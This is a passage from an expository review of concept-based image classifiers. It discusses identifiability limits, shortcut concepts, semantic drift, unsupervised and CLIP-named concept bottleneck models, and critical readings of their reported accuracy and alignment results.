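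Trained models did take these shortcuts. On the odd-or-even task, six kinds of model reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of at least 0.90 for the labels, but none exceeded 0.49 for the concepts. When the label was the sum itself, a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. Class labels can therefore be enough to preserve the intended concepts if the task is rich and the model's structure rules out the harmful transformations. Here, the network processed each digit separately, so it could not blend the two.

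Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if a task admits no shortcuts that map each concept to a definite value, then any model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. They assume that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability over several concept values does not improve the class prediction. A photograph of a bird from behind violates the first assumption if the beak is not visible.

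Even with concept labels, a model can learn the right concepts and combine them wrongly. In another experiment, the training pairs were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even, and the test pairs were even followed by odd. A model that subtracts the second digit's parity from the first's correctly gets 0, 0 and 1 in training, but wrongly gets −1 on the test pairs. Without concept labels, a concept bottleneck model's label score fell from 0.99 on familiar pairs to 0.01 on the new ones. With labels for every concept, it scored 0.40 on the new pairs, and it reached 0.97 only when it was also trained directly on the rule. If a model combines concepts wrongly, correcting one of them may not change the predicted class sensibly.

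### What images alone can determine

Older research tried to find concepts without labels. It aimed for disentangled representations, in which changing one underlying factor of the image, such as colour or position, changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee this without labels for arbitrary data.

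They suppose that two or more statistically independent factors $z$ generate the images, and that the learner has only the images. For any such $z$, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $h$ for which every entry of $h(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$, yet $h(z)$ has exactly the same probability distribution as $z$. The simplest case resembles the zebra example. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then so do

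$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two worlds could produce the same images with the same frequencies even if the factors of one are blends of the factors of the other. A representation that separates the factors of one world would then blend those of the other, and no one could tell from the images which world is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a later summary, points out that even infinitely many images would not help.

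The theorem doesn't cover training with class labels, and it doesn't show that learning must fail on real photographs. Real images have structure, and a method might happen to be biased toward the intended factors. Relying on that bias is an assumption about both the method and the data, and Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should state it openly. They trained over 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the results, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. Most of the datasets were simple synthetic images, so the experiments are limited evidence about photographs.

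Class labels can rule out the nonlinear scrambling that Locatello and colleagues describe. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), solving almost any classification task with the usual loss recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation, given certain assumptions about how the data arise. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives a similar result and adds that any directions that don't affect the class probabilities can remain arbitrary. Class labels still don't rule out replacing stripes and savanna with their half-sum and half-difference, because that transformation is linear. Narrowing the set of remaining transformations generally requires stronger assumptions, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes.

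### Alignment with a person's concepts

These results use the true factors as the standard for learned concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that the standard should be a particular person's vocabulary. Most people know that an apple is red without understanding the biology that ripened it, so a model that recovered the biological factors would not be interpretable to them.

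Marconato and colleagues imagine the person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene, and a display of the model's concept scores. If turning the "beak curvature" knob moves one score in a predictable way, the person can give that score the name. They call a model aligned if each of its scores has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one property that score $j$ tracks, $N_j$ is random noise and $\mu_j$ is some function. Two conditions apply. As long as the tracked property stays fixed, changing any other property must leave the score alone. And as the tracked property increases, the average score must always rise or always fall.

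The average of stripes and savanna violates the first condition, because moving a zebra to a zoo changes the average. That condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement alone is not enough. Suppose a model gives straight, slightly curved and strongly curved beaks scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The score depends only on curvature, but a person who saw it fall and then rise as curvature increased would have trouble saying what it measured. The second condition excludes this case.

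The basic account assumes that each property can change without affecting the others, that the noise terms are independent, and that the person already understands the properties. The properties may still often occur together, as stripes and savanna do. Marconato and colleagues then relax the first assumption. Related properties, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, may blend within their own group, and one property may cause another, as when heating metal changes its colour.

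Alignment rules out leakage, because an aligned score carries no information about other properties when those vary independently. But alignment is hard to check, because the test requires images in which one property changes and the rest don't. If every zebra stands on savanna, the photographs can't show the effect of removing only the stripes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that the variation available in the data limits what anyone can identify. Alignment also concerns properties of the scene rather than regions of the picture, so it gives no direct way to check which pixels a score uses.

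Marconato and colleagues don't present perfect alignment as sufficient or strictly necessary. People who are distracted or overloaded can misread a good explanation. Small differences in meaning rarely prevent communication, and in a model that sorts ripe apples, only the concepts that appear in its explanations need to be aligned. How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application.

### Does a concept need a name?

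One could object that names don't matter. If people can look at a dozen examples of a concept and then find more, they seem to understand it, even if their language has no word for it. Some models are designed to work this way. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), for instance, ties each concept to example parts.

It would also be a mistake to limit models to existing words.

 

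*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. A model that uses depth will look incoherent to this person until they grasp the concept of depth, which will also help them make better sense of the two distances.

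The objection is a sound reason to reject any rule that every concept must already have a name. But examples can leave a concept's meaning as ambiguous as class labels do. Twelve photographs of zebras on savanna illustrate "stripes" and "savanna" equally well, so a person who is confident they recognise the intended concept may be wrong.

In trained networks, the meaning assigned to a unit or vector can depend on the images used to assign it. Ramaswamy and colleagues took a network that classifies scenes and automatically labelled 123 of its units with the concept that best matched each unit's activity. They did this once with each of two image collections, and 60 units received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. They also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors separated their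 own examples well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 0 means perpendicular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes the same problem in a language model, where the sentences that most activated one unit suggested a different concept in each dataset.

People's ability to recognise a concept from example images is good evidence of its meaning only if their reading also holds for images chosen to separate rival readings. Images of zebras in zoos and horses on savanna, for example, help distinguish "zebra" from "savanna". The evidence is stronger if several people arrive at the same reading without prompting. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar condition for language models, that people independently recognise a concept from the evidence characteristic of it.

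An unnamed concept has no intended meaning until someone gives it one. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, observe that methods without concept labels leave this interpretation to the user. Once the user chooses a meaning, the concept can depart from it, as any other concept can depart from its intended meaning.

### Wrong from the start, or changing later

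Semantic drift is a gap between what a learned concept responds to and its intended meaning. The gap can exist as soon as a single training run ends, so the concept need not change over time, despite the word "drift". For example, a "stripes" score may measure savanna from the start because every zebra in the training images stood on savanna.

A concept can also start out right and change when the model trains again on new data. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, studied this in models that learn classes in successive batches, without access to the earlier photographs. Their models compare each position of the feature grid with prototypes, which are learned vectors that stand for parts such as a wing. They define "interpretability concept drift" as the average change in a prototype's similarity map:

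$$\text{ICD} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \big|\,\text{sim}(p^{t-1}, z_{ij}) - \text{sim}(p^{t}, z_{ij})\,\big|$$

Here $p^{t-1}$ and $p^t$ are the same prototype before and after batch $t$, $z_{ij}$ is the image's vector at one position, and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Rymarczyk and colleagues measured how far the maps from different stages overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.151 with ordinary continued training and 0.728 with their own method, which penalises changes in the region most similar to each old prototype.

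A high overlap shows that a concept stayed the same, which is good only if it had its intended meaning to begin with. A "wing" prototype that responded to the same branches in both measurements would have an overlap of 1.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, explain how trying to keep a model's concepts from changing can reinforce a mistaken one. A model that learns in stages can stay accurate while its attention moves from a bird's beak to the foliage. Some methods try to prevent this by saving a heat map of the model's attention to an image and penalising later departures from it. If the model was already using foliage when the map was saved, the penalty trains it to keep doing so in every later stage. Elisha and colleagues instead use a separate program to outline parts such as the beak, and take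 their training targets from those outlines. A method that keeps concepts from changing therefore also needs a check that they were right at the start.

*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses "semantic drift" differently, to mean shifts in the mean and spread of each class's feature vectors as a model learns new tasks. Features can shift this way without changing any concept's meaning, as long as the concept's vector and the class predictor shift with them.

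Sometimes people revise the intended meaning itself, as when a field guide redraws the line between two categories, and a model that keeps the old meaning is then wrong. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model's concepts were revised five times in succession. Its accuracy under the current definitions fell gradually from 90.6% to 86.5%, while a separate measure for concepts whose definitions had not changed stayed above 92%.

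## Concepts learned from class labels alone

A designer can build a concept-based classifier without concept labels. The model starts with a fixed number of concepts that have no meaning yet, and it trains on photographs labelled only by class. During training, each concept comes to respond to something in the photographs, and afterwards a person looks at the result and names the concept. Papers usually call this "unsupervised" concept learning, although Sinha and Zhang count the class labels as weak supervision.

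Very different concepts can produce the same class predictions, so models trained without concept labels need other training signals. Training may require a model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, for example, or to keep its concepts different from one another. These requirements rule out some sets of concepts, but none of them refers to a property that a person has named.

### Reconstruction, training patches and attention slots

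Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used image reconstruction to help learn concepts. One network turns the image into a few concept scores, a second computes a weight for each score from the same image, and the model adds up the weighted scores to get a total for each class. A decoder reconstructs the image from the scores alone, and training penalises differences from the original. Two other penalties keep most scores near zero and stop the weights from changing abruptly between similar images. The user sees each concept as the few training images that score highest on it.

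On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the concepts mostly captured conspicuous colours and patterns. The model misclassified one deer as a ship, and in its explanation a blue background counted against "deer". A background colour helps to reconstruct an image and often to classify it, so both training objectives favour concepts that respond to it.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a model that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, ten for each class. It measures the distance from each prototype to every position of the feature grid, and the closest match gives that prototype's score. Training pulls at least one position in every image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and pushes all positions away from the prototypes of other classes. The model then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from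 a training image of its class, so a person can look at the patch it came from. On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 points below that of an ordinary network.

Pushing classes apart makes it hard to learn a concept that many species share. If a thrasher prototype responds to curved beaks in general, it also responds to other curved-beaked birds, which training penalises. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) criticise prototype models for this, and because people often can't predict which patches the model will score as similar. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes also matched background. Chen and colleagues prune prototypes whose nearest patches come from a mixture of classes, which usually removes the background ones. But a prototype for a background that appears with only one species would not be pruned.

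Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the third early model, BotCL, in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. Each of its attention slots represents a concept with a learned vector, which the model compares with every position of the feature grid. The concept score is the total attention over the matching positions, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, and the class predictor receives only these scores. A contrastive loss makes the scores similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes. A consistency loss encourages each slot to attend to similar features in different images, and a distinctness loss encourages different slots to attend to different features. On CUB, BotCL reached 74.0% accuracy with the contrastive loss and 69.3% with a reconstruction loss in its place. Wang and colleagues had expected reconstruction to do worse, because natural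 photographs vary too much in layout to be reconstructed from a few scores.

Another test of BotCL used synthetic images for which the correct concepts were known. Combinations of five shapes determined the classes, and ten other shapes were irrelevant. With 15 concepts, BotCL classified 99.8% of the images correctly, but its concepts tended to cover several shapes at once. Their purity was 0.74, where 1 means one shape per concept. Compared with simple clustering of the network's features, which had a purity of 0.98 and an accuracy of 74.7%, training for the classes made the concepts more useful for classification but less pure.

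Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctness losses had little effect on BotCL's accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of concepts may be highly arbitrary, since different sets can classify about equally well. People still found patterns in the learned concepts. When Mechanical Turk workers picked phrases to describe attention maps for CUB concepts, pairs of workers chose the same phrase 53% of the time, compared with 60% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 20% for random scribbles.

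### An embedding and a prototype for each concept

In all three models a concept passes on a single number. That limits accuracy when there are only a few concepts, and De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, wanted few, because long explanations overload people. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model gives each concept a vector as well as a score. It processes an image $x$ in these steps:

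1. A frozen, pretrained network $g$ turns the image into features.
2. For each concept $j$, a small network $h_j$ turns those features into a concept embedding $\mathbf{c}_j = h_j(g(x))$. The embedding has 128 numbers, and the model computes it afresh for every image.
3. The model takes the dot product of the embedding and a learned prototype $\mathbf{t}_j$, which is the same for all images, and converts it to a probability: $\pi_j = \sigma(\mathbf{c}_j \cdot \mathbf{t}_j)$.
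4. It draws the concept score $\hat{c}_j$ at random, as 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli distribution). A standard approximation lets gradients pass through the draw during training.
5. For each class $i$, a network $\phi_i$ reads the embedding and produces a weight. The class total is $\sum_j \phi_i(\mathbf{c}_j)\,\hat{c}_j$.
6. A decoder receives the embeddings of the active concepts, with zeros in place of the others, and tries to redraw the image.

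Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, $\mathbf{t}_j$ does not come from a training patch. To find out what a concept represents, a person looks at the seven training images whose embeddings align best with the prototype.

This example works through one score, using invented numbers and embeddings of length two. The prototype is (1.5, −1), and a photograph of a thrasher gives the embedding (2, 1). The dot product is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so the model draws a 1 for this concept 88% of the time. Suppose that the weight network for "brown thrasher" computes the first number plus half the second. The weight is then 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is added to the total for "brown thrasher" when the concept is active.

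A second photograph gives the embedding (0, −2). The dot product is again 2 and the probability again 0.88, but the thrasher weight is now −1. As in a concept embedding model (CEM), the same score can therefore count for a species in one photograph and against it in another. De Santis and colleagues call the model locally interpretable because each prediction is a weighted sum of concept scores. But the weights vary between photographs, so the user has no fixed table of them to read, unlike in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

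To intervene and switch a concept on, De Santis and colleagues set its score to 1 and replace its embedding with the prototype. Unlike a correction in a CEM, this replacement erases any information the embedding held about the particular image. In the example, the thrasher weight becomes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in both photographs.

### The activation rate

Training maximises a sum of three terms:

$$E_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + E_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

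Here $q(c \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over concepts for an image, and $E_q$ means an average over draws from it. The first term rewards a good copy of the image $x$ and the second rewards the correct class $y$. De Santis and colleagues call them "representativity" and "completeness". The third, which they call "alignment", penalises the distance between the model's concept probabilities and a distribution $p(c)$ fixed in advance. That distribution says only that each concept is active with probability $\alpha$, for example 0.2. For one concept with probability $\pi$, the penalty is

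$$\pi \ln\frac{\pi}{\alpha} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose one photograph in five shows the concept. The table compares a model that makes a confident prediction for each photograph with one whose predictions give no information about whether the concept is present.

| Probabilities in the five photographs | Penalty computed for each photograph, then averaged | Penalty computed on the average probability |
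|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Enforcing the rate for each image would reward the model for predicting 20% for every image. De Santis and colleagues therefore average a concept's probability over a batch of training images and apply the penalty to the average. The batch penalty is zero in both rows, so only the other two terms distinguish the models. These terms favour the confident model, because when every probability is 0.2, a concept's embedding reaches the class predictor and the decoder only one time in five, at random.

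"Alignment" is a misleading name for this term. De Santis and colleagues plausibly argue that people can understand and change a yes-or-no concept more easily, but the penalty depends only on how often a concept is active. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a concept that correctly picked out a rare beak shape in 2% of the photographs would have a penalty of 0.15, while one that picked out an unrelated 20% of them would have none.

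The rate does prevent the model from classifying every image with the same single concept. Without it, a concept that was active in every image could pass on enough information through its embedding for the weight networks to classify the image without any other concept. But five concepts that were each active in a different fifth of the images would satisfy a rate of 0.2, and together they could still pass on enough information to classify every image. A model can therefore reach high class accuracy even if its concepts mean very little.

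### Accuracy with few concepts

De Santis and colleagues tested the model on seven tasks. Two used handwritten digits: classifying a digit as odd or even, and adding two digits. The other five used photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), skin lesions and CUB. These are the accuracies with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The last column includes Label-free CBM, whose concepts come from CLIP.

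| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | Learnable Concept-Based Model | Best other concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.0% (BotCL) |
| Sum of two digits | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% (ProtoPNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% (Label-free CBM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 50.8% (ProtoPNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 43.1% (Label-free CBM) |
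| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% (ProtoPNet) |
| CUB | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 58.8% (Label-free CBM) |

The paper says that the model's accuracy is never more than 1–2% below the ordinary network's, but its own figures show a gap of 7.4 points on CUB with ResNet-18. With a vision transformer instead, the gap shrank to 0.6 points (78.1% against 78.7%), so the loss may have more to do with the features than with the concepts.

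The lead over the other concept models is largest where there are few concepts for many classes, as on Tiny ImageNet. This would be expected if the embeddings carry class information that single scores can't. De Santis and colleagues varied the embedding length on two datasets, and on both, accuracy rose with length and then levelled off.

Some of the lead may also come from how they ran the older models. BotCL scored 51.1% on CUB in this comparison, against 74.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and ProtoPNet scored 55.8%, against 72.5% in theirs. Wang and colleagues warned that BotCL's training tends to fail when it has many concepts. They used 50 for CUB, so comparing it at 112 concepts may have put it at a disadvantage.

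To check that predictions depend on the concept scores, De Santis and colleagues flipped scores at random. Accuracy fell steeply on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but very little on skin lesions. Without special training, CEMs' predictions often change little when scores are changed, so the steep drops count in the model's favour. But a score can affect the prediction without representing a concept a person would recognise.

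### Matching concepts to labels after training

Five of the datasets come with human labels that can serve as a standard, and the model has no access to them during training. After training, the researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of learned concepts and human labels with the best total agreement. They then compute an F1 score for each pair, which combines the share of the concept's activations that are correct with the share of the labelled images on which the concept activates.

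| Model | Odd or even | Sum of digits | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL with reconstruction | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
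| Learnable Concept-Based Model | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The Learnable Concept-Based Model ranks first on every task, though it ties with Label-free CBM on skin lesions. The self-explaining neural network came second on both digit tasks, although the paper describes Label-free CBM as the runner-up in every case. It is striking that the Learnable Concept-Based Model did better than Label-free CBM, because only the latter was given the concepts to look for.

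An F1 of 0.55 on CUB is not high. A concept would score 0.55 if it were active in 100 photographs, correctly in 55 of them, and missed 45 others. The pairing also inflates every method's score, because the algorithm chooses the names after checking which ones fit. BotCL with reconstruction classified only 20% of the CUB photographs correctly and still had an F1 of 0.34, so concepts that capture little about the bird may still get a fair part of the score.

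The human labels used as the standard also differ between datasets. For CIFAR-100, they are 20 broad groups of classes, such as "large carnivores", and an image's class determines its group. A score of 0.60 there means that the model grouped the classes roughly as people did, which is a weaker achievement than finding visual properties such as stripes. The skin labels are finer diagnoses within the four classes. Of the photograph datasets, only CUB has labels for visible properties, and many of those occur only in particular species.

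The digit results are the most impressive, and class labels alone can't explain them. The models that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on a related odd-or-even task could solve it without distinguishing 2 from 4, and none scored above 0.49 for the digits. The Learnable Concept-Based Model reached 0.88, and its ten concepts matched the ten digits. Reconstruction probably helped, since a decoder can't redraw a 2 without information that separates it from a 4. Setting the number of concepts to ten also helped. The self-explaining network also reconstructs images but scored only 0.61, so the richer embeddings or the activation rate may also have contributed.

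The model's lead is much larger on the concept alignment score, where it scored 0.63 on CUB and no other method got above 0.15. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the 82 out of 100 that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported on CUB for a network trained without concept labels, so the F1 scores are the safer evidence.

### Seventy-two people and the top images

De Santis and colleagues also asked people whether the concepts made sense. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about the Learnable Concept-Based Model and half about BotCL. In one kind of question, participants saw five images and picked the one that did not belong. In another, they saw four images of a concept and chose which of several others completed the set. In the third, they described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

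With the new model, people found the intruder up to 25% more often and completed the set up to 64% more often. Their descriptions of a concept were also more alike, based on word similarity measured with a language model. This is good evidence that the top images for a concept look alike to people, and more so than BotCL's do. The study included no other method, so it can't show how the concepts compare with ProtoPNet's or with ones that people defined.

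A correct answer does not show that a participant had the right concept in mind. In the paper's example of an intruder question, the odd image out is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. Someone who noticed the bird and someone who noticed the coat would both choose that image and count as having understood. The naming task could reveal such differences, but even if people agreed on a name, that wouldn't show that the model used the property they named.

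The images in the study came from each concept's strongest examples. The classifier also uses concepts in images where the match is much weaker, but participants weren't asked about those images. One case in the paper suggests that these weaker matches matter. A CIFAR-100 concept whose top images are trucks became active for a photograph of a turtle and lowered the turtle's total, though the model still got the class right.

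### A concept for tree trunks

For one CUB photograph, the model correctly predicts a dark-eyed junco, a small grey songbird, from three concepts. De Santis and colleagues interpret these as the eyes and beak, the wings, and a tree trunk. They say the trunk is present but less relevant to the species.

It makes sense for this model to learn tree trunks, because the reconstruction error is summed over all the pixels and a trunk usually covers more of them than a beak does. If some species often perch on trunks, the concept also helps the model classify them. In CIFAR-10, one concept groups animals and objects on dark backgrounds, and another groups animals on light ones. The model used the first to recognise a cat and the second to recognise a truck. A CIFAR-100 concept for white backgrounds helped it identify a rat.

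A concept that responds to tree trunks is easy to understand if it is called "tree trunk", and a user can decide to ignore it. Giving it another name can mislead users. On CUB, the researchers paired the model's 112 concepts one-to-one with 112 bird attributes, so the trunk concept had to be matched with an attribute such as a wing colour or beak shape. The pair could even have a respectable F1 if the species that perch on trunks tend to have that attribute.

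### Finding concepts in networks that are already trained

Several later methods don't train concepts together with the classifier. They take a trained network and look for concepts in its features. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, argue that nobody can know in advance which concepts a network has learned. They collect its feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

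$$\min_{U, C}\ \lVert A - UC \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are concept vectors, the same for all images, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each image. Neither matrix may have negative entries. An image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept vector, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from these scores. Because the scores are almost never zero, nearly every concept would affect every prediction. Schrodi and colleagues therefore keep only the highest scores for each image. On ImageNet, the classifier then used an average of 42 concepts per image, compared with 3,000 when all scores were kept.

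Some concepts were also tested by editing photographs. Removing the blade from a picture of a saw lowered the picture's similarity to the "saw blade" concept from about 0.5 to about 0.25. This is more direct evidence of the concept's meaning than a set of top images, because it shows that the blade itself affected the score. The remaining 0.25 is harder to interpret, since similarities in this model are rarely zero.

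Norrenbrock and colleagues also start from a trained network, but they select some of its existing features and then change them. An optimisation step selects, for example, 50 features and assigns 5 of them to each class. It favours features that vary with the class and respond to different parts of the image. Further training then adapts the features to their assigned classes. Because classes share features, two similar species can differ in exactly one. In their example, this feature separates the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird, and they interpret it as the bronzed cowbird's red eye. A feature shared by many species can't simply encode one species' appearance, which addresses the main complaint about ProtoPNet, but it could still encode a habitat that those species share.

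Sparse autoencoders have since become a common source of concepts, and they produce far more of them. Among the five "unsupervised" models that Alshami and colleagues benchmark, one extracts 6,144 concepts from CLIP features that have only 768 numbers, and another extracts 8,192. The designer uses class labels only after these concepts have been created, to train the class predictor or decide which concepts to keep.

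*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses class labels to choose a small set of concepts. It trains an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on the same frozen features, then builds a list of concepts that predicts the teacher's output. Each round finds the images where the current list predicts that output worst, and within them the patches that affect the teacher's output but not yet the list's prediction. It then adds whichever concept active in those patches best accounts for the remaining error. Across six image datasets, the final lists averaged 145 concepts, and their accuracy was on average 0.4 points below the teacher's.

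Stammer and colleagues say that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concepts will reproduce it. They leave naming the concepts until the end, when the list is short enough for a person to check every name. They recommend this check because an accurate name doesn't show whether the classifier has a good reason to use the concept.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) treats the name of a discovered concept as a hypothesis about what the unit does. The method uses a model to label grids of 25 images for the presence of the named concept, then trains new concept scores on those labels. This ties each score to the name but replaces the discovered concept with a new one that may respond to different evidence.

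### A planted green dot

In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) extend BotCL's attention slots to every layer of a frozen vision transformer and test the method on medical images. Twelve slots in each of 12 layers give 144 concepts, and each concept adds non-negative evidence to the classes. The method then regroups the concepts into four to six axes, each with two poles that favour different diagnoses. The evidence on all the axes adds up exactly to the classifier's total, apart from a constant for each class. A medical vision-language model then generates candidate names for the poles.

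Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in a set of skin images and on 5% of the other lesions, then trained the model on the diagnoses. When they moved the dot to the other lesions in the test images, accuracy fell by 25 points. Twelve of the 144 concepts responded to the dot, and which twelve did so depended on the random starting point of training. After the concepts were regrouped, one pole of one axis carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and the vision-language model's label for it was "a green dot". Removing that axis raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58% to 78%.

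A model trained on class labels will readily learn a concept that has nothing to do with the disease, and may spread it across many units, so that a person looking at top images could miss it. The experiment also shows that the right kind of regrouping can reveal such a concept. A dot is an easy case, though, because it has a simple name and the researchers knew what to look for.

The axes can also recover structure that the labels leave out. One blood-cell classifier was trained with two merged labels, "immature granulocyte" and "neutrophil", which together cover five stages of maturation. One of its axes still put the five stages in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

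Concepts learned from class labels alone can differ between training runs. Huang and colleagues compared concept axes from runs that differed only in their random starting point. Without a training term that ties the runs together, the typical axis had a close counterpart in the other runs (a correlation of 0.84), but the worst-matched axis had almost none (0.19). With the term, even the worst-matched axis had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. They note that the term enforces this agreement, which does not emerge on its own.

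Runs that share their training images can also learn the same shortcut. On chest X-rays, one axis tracked whether the film was taken from the front or the back. Hospitals often X-ray sicker patients in bed, from the front, so the view is a clue to the diagnosis. The classifier's AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) was 0.88 when the view fitted the usual pattern for a disease and 0.66 when it didn't. Huang and colleagues could identify this axis because the dataset records the view of every film. Their method does not guarantee that an axis represents a single clinical variable, and clinicians have not yet checked the axes' names in a blinded test.

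## Concepts named by vision-language models

Concepts learned from class labels have no names until a person interprets them. A designer can instead start with the names. A language model lists properties that should help to recognise each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP estimates which photographs show each property. These estimates serve as concept labels, so every score in the finished classifier has a name without anyone labelling concepts by hand. Whether a "curved beak" score actually indicates a curved beak depends on which features the vision-language model uses to match those words to a photograph.

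### The label-free concept bottleneck model

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a four-step procedure for turning a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. Several later methods use parts of this procedure.

The first step is to build the concept list by prompting GPT-3, an early large language model, separately for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second prompt is meant to bring in surroundings, so the list for a fish may well include a pond. For the bird photographs in CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt.

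The second step removes bad concepts. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP does not match strongly to any training image. Some concepts that no photograph could show still get through, because CLIP computes a similarity for any phrase. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice" in the filtered list for CUB.

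The third step trains the concept scores. CLIP computes the similarity $P_{ij}$ between every training image $i$ and every concept $j$. A new layer of weights $W_c$ then turns the network's features $f(x)$ into one score per concept, and training makes each score rise and fall across the images as CLIP's similarity does. If $q_j$ lists the scores for concept $j$ on all the training images and $P_j$ lists CLIP's similarities, training maximises

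$$\text{sim}(q_j, P_j) = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{P}_j^{\,3} \rVert}$$

The bars mean that each list has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each entry. A similarity two standard deviations above the mean becomes 8, while a similarity half a standard deviation above it becomes 0.125, so the images with the most extreme similarities dominate the training. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on images held back from training.

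The last step is to fit a class predictor on the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights, few enough for a person to read.

The result was the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0% of the images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB it reached 74.3%, against 76.7%.

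CLIP's training doesn't tie the words "curved beak" to an actual beak, so a score that copies CLIP has the same weakness. Later tests also suggest this weakness, since label-free scores barely fall when researchers delete the image region that shows the concept.

### Labels from an object detector

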